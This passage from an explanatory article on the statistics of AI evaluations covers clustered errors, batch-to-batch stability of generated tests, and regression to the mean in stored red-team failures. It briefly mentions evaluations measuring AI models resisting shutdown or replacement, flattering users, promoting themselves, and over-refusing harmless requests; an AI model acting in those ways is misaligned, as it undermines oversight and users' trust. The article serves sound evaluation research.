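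Miller treats such groups as *clusters*. His clustered standard error first adds up how far the cases in each cluster *c* lie from the average score, then squares each cluster's total:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

When the cases in a cluster tend to fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, so the error grows. If every cluster has *m* cases with a correlation *r* between them, the variance is approximately 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the cases were independent. For a paired comparison, Miller applies the same calculation to the differences between the two models' scores rather than to the scores themselves.

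In the extreme case the variants within a scenario are equally likely to fail. The 200 cases are then equivalent to 40 cases with five answers each, because a near-copy tests the model's luck again but not its response to a new situation. With the split of noise assumed above, the standard errors in points are:

| | 200 distinct scenarios | 40 scenarios, 5 equivalent variants each |
|---|---|---|
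| Failure rate of one version | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Difference, separate cases | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Difference, same cases | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Clustering doubles the first two errors but adds only about 30% to the third, because the paired difference contains little data noise and prediction noise is independent even between identical cases. Real variants should fall between the two columns.

On existing tests, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1 to just over 3 times as large as simple ones. The ratio was largest for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. In simulations, Mandujano Reyes found average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1.

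Kaplan's test is structured like many generated sets. For each behaviour he used 30 basic questions, and a model wrote six paraphrases of each, giving 180 prompts. He paired the answers prompt by prompt but treated the 30 questions as the independent units. To estimate the error, he drew 30 questions at random with replacement, each with all its paraphrases, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, also resamples whole clusters, whether of related questions or of repeated answers to one case, since repeated answers don't count as separate cases.

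With 30 questions, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models nearer the middle of the scale, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, and adding paraphrases of the same 30 would not have the same effect.

Tasks in a cluster can be much more strongly correlated than paraphrases of one question. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a feedback tool for coding models on 1,000 web-development tasks. The tasks are grouped into 50 projects of 20, and a model that fails a task twice never reaches the rest of that project. In one category of five projects, the pass rate fell from 38% to 17% between two runs, both with the tool switched off. If the category's 100 tasks were independent, that drop would be more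 than three standard errors. But Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 24 points per project, which gives a standard error of at least 11 points for five projects. By that estimate, the 21-point drop, which was noise, is less than two standard errors.

### Does the smaller error apply only to the stored cases?

One objection to freezing test cases is that it increases precision by narrowing the question, so the small error might hold only for these 200 cases. Psychologists had the same argument in the 1970s about the words used in their experiments.

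*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment from Coleman that Herbert Clark used in 1973. One experimenter wants to show that people do better at a task with nouns than with verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. Each picks a few nouns and a few verbs at random. The first happens to pick easy nouns, and the second happens to pick easy verbs. If both test enough people, each can get a statistically significant result because the difference is real for those particular words, but neither has shown anything about nouns and verbs in general.

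They mistakenly treated the words as *fixed*, as if no other words mattered, when the words were a random sample and the claim was about the whole language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psycholinguists now routinely use statistical models that treat both the people and the words as random samples, and *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across 54 languages, uses models of the same form.

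Whether the fallacy affects a frozen set depends on how the team calculates the error. If the team runs both versions several times on the stored cases and reports the spread, it captures only prediction noise and treats the cases as fixed, as Clark criticised. Miller's paired error treats the cases as a sample from a much larger population. It includes the paired data noise, which is how much the difference between the versions varies from case to case. It therefore applies to other cases from the same source, if the stored ones are a fair sample and the team has allowed for clusters. The error is small because the difference varies less between cases than the scores do.

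Reporting only the run-to-run spread is still common. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic language models, averages scores over three runs that differed only in random seed. Its smallest model scored 71.5%, plus or minus 1.7 points, on a test of Arab culture with about 180 questions. For one run at that score, the simple formula gives a total error of about 3.4 points, so the reported figure covers only about a quarter of the variance. It measures how much the score would move if someone ran the same questions again, which isn't enough to tell whether the model knows more about Arab culture than a rival two points behind.

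Sometimes the stored cases really are all that matters. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions. A team might likewise have 50 requests that its chatbot must always refuse, or want to know only whether an update broke something that used to work. Prediction noise is then the right error to report. For the running example, with one answer per case:

| What the team claims | Which error to report | Size |
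|---|---|---|
| Version 2 is better on these 200 cases | Prediction noise only | 2.0 points |
| Version 2 is better on cases like these from the same generator | Paired error, clustered by scenario | 2.2 to 2.8 points |
| Version 2 fails 20% of what this generator writes | Error of one score, plus batch variance | 4.1 points or more |
| Version 2 is better, judging by a separate batch for each version | Unpaired error, plus batch variance | 5.8 points or more |

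The last two errors are larger if many cases are variants of the same scenarios. The third affects a frozen set as much as a new one. If a stored batch is 3 points too hard, every version scores 3 points too low, and this error cancels only when one version's score is subtracted from another's. A team can therefore measure version 2's improvement quite precisely and still be unsure how often either version fails.

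Clark's objection still partly applies to batches, because a set frozen from one run of a generator contains 200 cases but only one batch. If version 2's advantage varies between batches with a standard deviation of 2 points (the interaction described earlier), the error of the difference for the generator's output in general is 3.0 points instead of 2.2, and more cases from the same run can't bring it below 2. This variation can't be estimated from one batch. Drawing the frozen set from several runs of the generator, and recording which run each case came from, would make the variation measurable and reduce its contribution to the error. Even then, the error would apply only to that generator's cases.

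## How far do levels and rankings move when the cases are regenerated?

The 3-point batch effect in the last section was an assumption. A few projects have generated the same kind of test several times and compared the results. These can be stable in two ways. A model's *level* is stable if its score is about the same on every batch. A *ranking* is stable if the models come in the same order on every batch.

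Suppose a team measures the failure rates of three chatbots on two batches:

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 15% | 22% |
| Chatbot Y | 20% | 27% |
| Chatbot Z | 30% | 37% |

Batch B adds 7 points to every failure rate, so every level changes but the order stays the same. Apart from noise, only an interaction between models and batches can change the order, and an interaction that just widens or narrows the gaps does not. This holds only if all three chatbots are tested on the same batch, because otherwise the batch effect can reverse the order.

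Levels can also be stable when the ranking isn't. Three chatbots that fail 20.0%, 20.4% and 20.8% of cases can swap places if each score moves by half a point. So a ranking's stability depends on how far apart the models' scores are, as well as on the cases.

### Bloom's repeated suites

Gupta and colleagues use error bars to show the standard deviation across the three suites for each of the 16 models and four behaviours in the Bloom release. They describe the variation as generally low but do not quantify it. Small error bars are weaker evidence that levels are stable than they appear to be.

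With an elicitation rate of 20%, the scores of suites of 100 independent conversations have a standard deviation of 4.0 points by chance alone. A batch effect with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise this only to

$$\sqrt{4.0^2 + 3.0^2} = 5.0$$

so the bar would be a quarter longer. A standard deviation calculated from three suites is also very imprecise. If the true value is 5 points, the calculated one can easily be anything from 0.8 to 9.6. One bar therefore can't show whether there is a batch effect. Pooling all 64 combinations of model and behaviour would give an estimate accurate to about 6%, enough to tell 4 points from 5. Many bars may also be short simply because the model rarely shows the behaviour: at an elicitation rate of 2%, chance variation is only 1.4 points.

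Gupta and colleagues found larger variation for self-preservation (a model resisting shutdown or replacement) when GPT-5 ran the test and Grok 4 was the target. They attribute this to GPT-5's inconsistent scoring as a judge and to the length of the conversations, so the larger variation isn't evidence that the scenarios differed more from suite to suite.

They also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little between runs when a scenario's average was very high or very low, and a lot when it was in the middle. This is partly because an average near 1 or 10 on a ten-point scale leaves little room for variation. Five altered copies of the same scenario showed the same pattern as five repeats. This fits the earlier assumption that near-copies behave much like repeated runs, though it doesn't prove that the spread is equally large.

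Bloom's comparisons between models are unpaired because each model had its own suites. For two models with elicitation rates near 20%, each measured on 300 conversations, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, or 4.1 with the assumed batch effect. With that effect included, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

Larger differences still show up on separate suites. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give a model ten different quirks, such as flattery, and compared each quirky version with the ordinary model. Bloom clearly distinguished the quirky version from the ordinary model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the version told to do it.

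In another test, Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias in the same order as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The levels can't be compared, because Anthropic measured how much a model's preference changed when an option carried its name, while Bloom measured how often the model preferred itself. The matching order is encouraging, but a random order of four models would match 1 time in 24.

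### Changing the models or settings behind the test

All the Bloom suites in the main comparison came from fixed configurations. When Gupta and colleagues also changed parts of the configuration, the levels moved much more.

The comparison of four rollout models mentioned earlier used scenarios for three of the quirks and the same judge throughout. One quirk was to grow more energetic as the conversation went on. With three of the rollout models, the quirky version scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5 it still scored higher, but by only 1 point. A team that changed its rollout model between two runs could easily mistake such a drop for an improvement in the target.

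Changing the ideation model changed the scenarios. Asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Gupta and colleagues classified these questions without giving them to a target, so the effect on scores is unknown. They report in the main text that the ideation model's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but in the appendix they report that switching reasoning off spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

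To see whether rankings survive a change of settings, they ranked the four Claude models for self-preferential bias under several configurations and calculated *Kendall's W*, a measure of agreement between rankings. For *n* models ranked under *m* settings, with *R*ᵢ the sum of model *i*'s ranks, it is

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the rank sums are all equal. It can be converted into the average correlation between the rankings from two settings:

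| What they varied | W | Average rank correlation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts, 0 to 4 | 0.66 | about 0.58 |
| Maximum conversation length, 1 to 10 turns | 0.63 | about 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the models running the test | 0.38 | about 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues call the ranking mostly robust to the first two changes. That seems generous, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every configuration, which is enough to explain both values of W. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three are in random order, W averages about 0.7. The test reliably identified the least biased model, but its ordering of the other three may have been random. W can't fall below 0.6 if the same model always ranks last, so at 0.38 different models must have ranked last or some must have tied for last.

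### Three runs of SSP-Bench

Deniz and colleagues measured the stability of rankings directly by running the whole SSP-Bench pipeline three times for each of four kinds of test. The runs used the same instructions and sources, such as Wikipedia for factual questions, but different random seeds, so each run produced new cases.

They compared the rankings with *Kendall's τ*. For every pair of models, two runs either agree about which is better or disagree. With *C* agreements and *D* disagreements,

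$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} \qquad \text{Stability} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{C}{C + D}$$

If there are no ties, their stability score is simply the share of pairs that stay in the same order. Two random rankings would score about 0.5, so the scale effectively starts there. The last column converts the scores into numbers of pairs, assuming that all 24 models count:

| Test | Stability | Average τ | Pairs that change order, out of 276 |
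|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.978 | 0.956 | about 6 |
| Safety | 0.966 | 0.932 | about 9 |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.927 | 0.854 | about 20 |
| Hallucination (stating false facts) | 0.868 | 0.736 | about 36 |

These rankings are stable, and the differences between the rows have fairly ordinary explanations. The privacy test fills fixed templates with new invented names and addresses, so its batches are very similar. The models are far apart on the safety test, with scores from 51.7% to 99.4%. On the hallucination test, 22 of the 24 models score between 82.5% and 92.9%, and three are tied at 91.0%. With 1,281 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so many neighbouring models should swap places between runs.

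The runs weren't fully independent. Each new run avoided repeating cases from earlier runs, which should make the batches less alike. Every run also dropped cases that a small panel of models all passed or all failed, which would tend to make the batches more alike in difficulty.

The four stability scores don't measure levels, so they would be exactly the same if every model had scored 10 points lower in the second run. Deniz and colleagues don't report the models' scores for each run, but another of their experiments gives some indication of how far levels can move. In it, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash replaced the three small open models on the panel that guides the generator's difficulty. The new panel refused 76.8% of the safety prompts, compared with 58.6% for the old one.

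The models' safety rankings before and after the change agreed closely (τ = 0.928), and refusal rates changed by 0.1 points on average. That average may make the levels look more stable than they were, because rises and falls can cancel out. The two versions also seem to have shared many cases, since Deniz and colleagues compare the panels case by case on 1,626 of them.

The same experiment on the hallucination test is better evidence, because the two sets of questions did not overlap. One had 4,668 questions with an average difficulty of 0.261, and the other had 4,745 with an average of 0.262. A model-written test can evidently keep a steady average level when it is large and draws its facts from the same source in the same way. The rankings also agreed more closely (τ = 0.969) than those from ordinary reruns (0.736). The larger number of questions may be the reason, though Deniz and colleagues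 don't discuss it.

Their safety levels call for some caution in any case. The main results give GPT-4o a safety rate of 68.0% and Gemma-3-27B a rate of 85.5%. An appendix that compares two judges gives 42.0% and 13.5% for the same models under the same main judge, with no explanation for the difference.

### Why the gap from older tests is not all due to freshness

Deniz and colleagues also compared their new rankings with those from aiXamine, a collection of existing fixed tests. For safety, τ was −0.016, so the two rankings agreed on about half of the pairs, no better than chance.

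Most of the disagreement arose because the old score averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. Models that refuse a lot did well on the seven and badly on the two, so these differences largely cancelled out in the average. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670. τ was 0.649 for over-refusal and 0.567 for hallucination. All three values are clearly lower than the agreement between SSP-Bench's own runs, which is expected because different people built the tests in different ways.

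The levels differed too. GPT-4o's safety rate was 97.3% on the old tests and 68.0% on the new one, and Gemini 3's fell from 93.1% to 55.5%. As well as being new, the cases in the new test were selected to be hard and to separate models, which lowers scores even if no model has seen any of the prompts before. The drops alone therefore don't show that these models had memorised the old prompts.

SSP-Bench first writes a large pool of candidates and runs a panel of models on all of them. If a share *p* of the panel passes a case, the case's difficulty is 1 − *p* and its separability is

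$$p(1 - p)$$

Separability is greatest, at 0.25, when half the panel passes a case. A case that 95% of the panel passes gets 0.0475, about a fifth of that. The selection gives separability the most weight and also rewards difficulty, variety and distance from the old tests. For safety, it kept 1,768 of 4,656 candidates. If a model failed 10% of the whole pool, or 466 cases, and the selection happened to keep all of them, the model would fail 26% of the final test with no change in its behaviour on fresh prompts.

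Selection matters less for the stability of the rankings. When Deniz and colleagues drew random subsets from the safety pool instead, stability fell only from 0.966 to 0.945. The models' average scores on those random subsets would help show how much of the drop in level came from selection, but the published comparison reports only how well the subsets rank and separate the models. The random subsets also differ from the old tests in their sources and prompts, so any remaining gap in scores wouldn't necessarily be due to freshness.

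A similar gap appears in a test of document search. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, generated questions designed to cover many kinds of request and levels of difficulty. Every search system they tested succeeded on 91% of the human-written questions about one collection of documents, but on only 12% of the generated ones. The generated questions were much better at telling systems apart. That makes them useful for choosing a system, but a fall in scores after switching to them would mostly reflect the change of test. (The repeated runs in this study used the same generated questions, so they don't show how much a second batch would differ.)

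### The ImageNet replication

The best-known attempt to rebuild a test set predates model-written cases. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new 10,000-image test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hiring workers on the same platform to check the labels under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, with 2,000 new images.

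Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, chance would explain about one point. The order of the models, however, hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
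| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation between the two scores well. In percentages, it is

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69. A positive slope preserves the order, but a slope other than 1 means that the gaps between models change as well as the levels. On CIFAR-10, an improvement of 1 point on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones.

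The newest models lost less accuracy on the new images than the older ones did. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity for tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates.

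The new test set was meant to match the original in difficulty, as measured by *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this matching was biased. Suppose 7 of 10 workers approve an image. If the image comes from a pool of mostly poor images, its share is probably too high by chance, and asking more workers would bring it below 70%. This is less likely for an image from a better pool. The new images came from the poorer pool, so they were harder to recognise than their measured frequencies suggested.

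After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop. The same bias can affect an evaluator who matches a new batch to an old one by running a few models once on each case, because cases that look equally hard in one noisy measurement may not be equally hard on average.

### Arithmetic questions and mazes

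In the ImageNet study, people chose the new cases. A program can instead generate them by a fixed rule, which should make batches easier to compare, but the rule can still change the level of scores.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. They reported that scores varied considerably between versions of the same questions, and that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions than on the originals. They took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile and perhaps closer to matching familiar patterns.

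There are only 100 original questions, so the score of a model that answers 80% of them correctly has a standard error of 4 points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested 20 of the models again, treating all versions of a question as one group. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had denied this. After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8 models.

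A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model did equally well on both sets. The number of models that declined is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all of them answered the same questions with the same larger numbers. A batch effect pushes every model in the same direction, so 25 models that decline together are not independent pieces of evidence.

Yang, Zhao and Xie (2024), in *AQA-Bench*, give the clearest figures for what happens when the rule stays the same. Their program sets puzzles, such as finding a hidden number or exploring a network of connected points. They generated four sets of 400 cases for each puzzle and ran two small models on all of them. The models' random sampling was off, so the variation came from the cases. The table gives the lowest and highest average error over the four sets:

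| Puzzle | Llama2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number | 25.6–27.1% | 45.9–49.2% |
| Exploring a network, depth first | 58.1–61.8% | 63.5–65.0% |
| Exploring a network, breadth first | 59.7–61.2% | 83.9–85.5% |

The levels moved by at most 3.7 points, which chance can explain with 400 cases. The two models' ranges never overlap on this measure, so the ranking would have been the same even if each model had been tested on a different set. On a secondary measure of efficiency in the breadth-first puzzle, the ranges overlap (9.26 to 9.80 for Llama2 and 9.43 to 10.39 for Vicuna, where lower is better), so using separate sets could have reversed the ranking. After this check, AQA-Bench reported results only for the first set, which had been stored.

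Unlike a language model, a program like AQA-Bench's draws each puzzle independently, so nothing shifts a whole batch at once. We therefore can't assume that the spread in Bloom is as small as in AQA-Bench.

### One new batch or one for every version

A team choosing between several models can reasonably generate one new batch and rank them all on it. The ranking is fairly safe where the gaps are large compared with the paired error, and models with close scores should count as tied. The ranking applies only to the kind of test in the batch. Another set of safety prompts can produce a noticeably different order, as the agreement of only 0.670 between SSP-Bench and the older refusal tests shows.

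A chart that scores each new version on a new batch is much harder to interpret. On ImageNet, NASNet-A-large is better than ResNet-152 by 4.2 points on the old images and by 5.2 on the new ones. If researchers had tested ResNet-152 on the old set and NASNet-A-large on the new one, accuracy would have appeared to fall by about 6 points, from 78.3% to 72.2%, even though NASNet-A-large is more accurate on both sets.

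Such a chart can be informative when a fixed program draws the cases independently, because ordinary sampling error then covers the difference between batches. If a language model generates the cases, the team first has to measure how much scores vary between batches by testing one unchanged model on several of them. In the running example, with 200 cases per batch and a batch effect of 3 points, a change between versions would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from noise. That threshold applies only while the generator and the rule for selecting cases stay the same. After either changes, the team can't use earlier batches to estimate how large the next shift might be.

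## Is a stored set of one model's past failures a fair test of the next model?

The frozen sets discussed so far kept every case from a batch, whether the model passed or failed it. Many evaluators keep only the failures, since an attack that worked once seems the best one to try again. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) turns this into a procedure. A case becomes a candidate for storage if its score is too low, its risk level is too high, its scores differ too much across three languages, or a human reviewer rejects the answer. The failure cases then enter "regression batches" for later rounds.

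The old model failed every case in such a set, so its failure rate there is 100% by construction. Comparing the next model's rate with that figure makes almost any model look like an improvement.

### An unchanged model appears to improve

Suppose a team runs 1,000 hostile prompts once against version 1 of its chatbot and stores the ones that succeed. Unknown to the team, the prompts fall into three groups:

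| Prompts | Chance that version 1 fails | Failures stored after one run | Failures when version 1 runs those again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 64 |
| 400 | 25% | 100 | 25 |
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| **All 1,000** | **19%** | **190** | **about 89** |

On a second run, version 1 fails only about 47% of the 190 stored prompts. If version 2 behaves exactly like version 1, the team will see the failure rate fall from 100% to about 47% and may well credit its latest safety training for the drop.

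More than half of the stored prompts come from the middle group, which version 1 usually passes. They are in the set because version 1 happened to fail them when the set was collected, and it will usually pass them on the next run. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a group chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. Here it comes from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same case. If version 1 got the same result on a given prompt every time, it would fail all 190 again.

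Failures among the 810 prompts that version 1 passed rise from zero to about 101, or 12%. The two groups together still have 190 failures, so the failure rate on the full set remains 19%.

The same effect can hide a decline. Suppose version 2 is worse on all three groups, with failure rates of 90%, 35% and 5%. It fails 25.5% of the full set, compared with 19% for version 1. But it fails only 57% of the stored failures, which looks like a large improvement on version 1's 100%.

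The size of the effect depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. If *p* is the chance that the model fails a given case, and *p̄* is the average over all cases, the share of stored failures that it fails again is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \bar{p} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}} = 0.19 + \frac{0.053}{0.19} \approx 0.47$$

Var(*p*) is the data noise from the earlier section on precision. Under that section's assumptions (a failure rate of 20% and data noise of 0.12), the model would fail again on 80% of its stored failures. If data noise were half the total variance, as in Wang's rule of thumb, it would fail again on 60%.

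### How often failures recur in practice

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on *AgentLens*, a test of coding assistants. The test has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for a total of 32 points. GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 points, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. By their counts, a point that failed in one run failed in another only about 53% of the time.

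Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model so that any instability would show. A much stronger or weaker model would probably have had fewer points that could change, which is consistent with the repeated Bloom scenarios described earlier, where middling scores varied most. The overall quality score was steady, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but a steady total does not guarantee that the same cases will fail next time.

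Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured regression to the mean directly. They reanalysed a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can load. For each combination of agent and task, they set aside one run with skills and one without, then used the remaining runs to pick the combinations where skills seemed to do harm. For those combinations, skills lowered the score by an average of 56.2 points in the runs used for picking, but by 9.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8) in the runs set aside.

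Most, but not all, of the apparent harm disappeared, so the harm in the selected combinations wasn't purely bad luck. Zhang and Long warn against reading the ratio of the two figures as the share of harm that is real. The runs set aside may have had the same disturbances as the others, such as a faulty connection.

They also tested a rule that loads skills only when the agent scores below 80% without them. The rule gained 2.9 points on the same runs that had guided its choices. They then shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills", so that skills could have no effect, and the rule still appeared to gain 4.5 points. On the runs set aside, it gained 0.1 points. A team can run the same check on its own data by shuffling the labels of two model versions, repeating the selection and measuring the apparent improvement.

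Regression to the mean doesn't explain every change between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared model versions question by question and found that questions with low scores mostly improved while those with high scores mostly got worse. But Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Chance alone should not produce differences between subjects, so some of these changes were probably real. A test set containing only the older version's mistakes would have missed the newer version's losses on questions the older one answered correctly.

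### Cases chosen against one model

Running version 1 again gives the team a fairer starting point of 47%, but the stored prompts still target version 1's particular weaknesses. Another model with different weaknesses can do better on them without being any safer overall. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' chances of failing each case, the share of version 1's stored failures that the other model fails is

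$$\bar{p}_2 + \frac{\text{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}{\bar{p}_1}$$

All the models in this table fail 19% of the full 1,000 prompts, and their chances of failure are equally spread out. They differ only in how closely their weaknesses match those of version 1:

| Model | Share of the 190 stored prompts it fails |
|---|---|
| Version 1, run again | 47% |
| Close relative (correlation 0.8) | 41% |
| More distant model (correlation 0.5) | 33% |
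| Model with unrelated weaknesses | 19% |

Even the close relative looks 6 points safer than version 1, and the unrelated model looks 28 points safer.

Researchers encountered this problem when they began collecting test questions designed to fool models. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people tried to write examples that a model would get wrong and another person would get right. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third.

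*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later tested a range of models on these examples. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of RoBERTa-Large, so it wasn't the exact model the examples had been written to fool. Bad luck in one training run therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and copies of the same model evidently share weaknesses.

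They also ran a larger experiment with 18 models and four existing test sets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the examples that were easy for the classifiers, and ranked all 18 models on the rest. Almost every model fell in the ranking when the filter used its own representations, usually by several places, and none rose. The order of the other models changed too. Part of that was probably noise, because on one of the sets every model scored 45% or below after the strongest filter, and small differences can reorder models with such similar scores.

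The remaining examples were also ones on which human annotators had disagreed more often. Stored failures can concentrate scoring errors in a similar way. In the running example, a judge that wrongly marks 2% of acceptable answers as failures would add about 16 false failures to the 190 real ones, so about 8% of the stored set would be false failures.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that tests built from an older model's failures reward models for being different rather than better. A developer could climb the ranking by avoiding the old model's training data, because the new model would then make different mistakes, which the test doesn't contain. Bowman and Dahl also pointed out that filtering removes cases that test skills the old model has mastered, even if the task requires those skills. In a safety test,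 a request that version 1 always refused will not be in the stored set, so the test will not show the decline if version 2 starts to comply with it.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), whose *Dynabench* platform collects such examples in repeated rounds, were less worried. They acknowledged that the examples might depend too heavily on the model used to collect them, but noted that Adversarial NLI did not give dramatically different results across models. RoBERTa-Large's low score is evidence against that view, though Phang and colleagues thought two models were too few to support a firm conclusion about examples written by people.

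Recent evidence is mixed. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 cases. A case qualified only if GPT-4o-mini had answered the original medical question wrongly in all eight attempts. Nine frontier models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test, and one did not drop at all. Questions that one model reliably fails may therefore be little harder for others. But the comparison is loose because answering a medical question differs from finding an error in someone's reasoning, and the subset had three other selection rules.

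For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote grammar questions in 30 languages and selected those that were hardest for current frontier models. The best system tested scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score shows how models handle the hardest questions, but it is low partly because the questions were selected for difficulty. A new model from an unrelated family could have an advantage over the models used to select the questions.

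### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least work is to rerun version 1 on the stored cases at the same time as version 2 and compare the two new results. In the example, this takes 190 runs and replaces the false starting point of 100% with 47%. Version 1 must still be available, which a team using another company's model can't take for granted. The rerun also doesn't remove the 6-point advantage of the close relative in the table.

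Keeping the cases that version 1 passed removes that advantage, because the full set favours neither model. The cost is 1,000 runs per version instead of 190. A team that can't afford this could keep all 190 failures and a random 190 of the 810 passes, then give each group its original weight:

$$\text{failure rate} = 0.19 \times \text{rate on old failures} + 0.81 \times \text{rate on old passes}$$

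For the unchanged model, this gives 0.19 × 47% + 0.81 × 12.4%, or 19%, as it should. The standard error is about 2.1 points, no better than a plain random sample of 380 from the original 1,000 would give. The extra failures are useful for studying known faults, but they do not make the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

A team can also confirm each failure by repetition before storing it. In the example, stricter rules have these effects:

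| Rule for storing a case | Cases stored | Share version 1 fails next time | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once | 190 | 47% | 0 |
| Fails 2 times out of 2 | 89 | 64% | 190 |
| Fails 3 times out of 3 | 57 | 74% | 279 |
| Fails 5 times out of 5 | 33 | 79% | 379 |

Repetition removes most of the lucky hits, but the rate never reaches 100% because even the most effective prompts work only 80% of the time, so version 1 still needs a fresh run before any comparison. The stricter rules also discard nearly all of the 400 prompts that work a quarter of the time, although these cause more than half of version 1's failures. For rare but serious behaviour, that loss could outweigh the benefit of removing lucky hits.

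Repetition doesn't correct for cases that are matched to one model's weaknesses. To avoid such cases, the team has to select cases using models that it won't later compare, as SSP-Bench does with its separate panel. This requires extra runs on the panel and may yield fewer cases that challenge the models being compared. The panel also shouldn't include close relatives of those models.

Kiela and colleagues recommend using several model architectures and several training runs of each. More training runs reduce the influence of one run's peculiarities, but only different architectures help with weaknesses that all copies of a model share. They acknowledge that a panel can't include future models. They expect, but don't guarantee, that a varied panel will be a reasonable approximation if its models are good enough at the task. Collecting examples this way also costs more, about $1.00 each in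 Adversarial NLI compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier sets whose writers weren't trying to fool a model.

Another option is to make cases harder without looking at anyone's errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of judge models, first built a hard set from the 245 of 2,092 items that at least one of its seven judges got wrong. To avoid testing judges on items chosen for their own errors, it then had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a small flaw to the better answer in each pair and extra true statements to the worse one. Only 139 of 288 attempts worked. Cases of invented facts made up 62% of the first set and 28% of the second, so a judge's scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

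### Checking that known faults stay fixed

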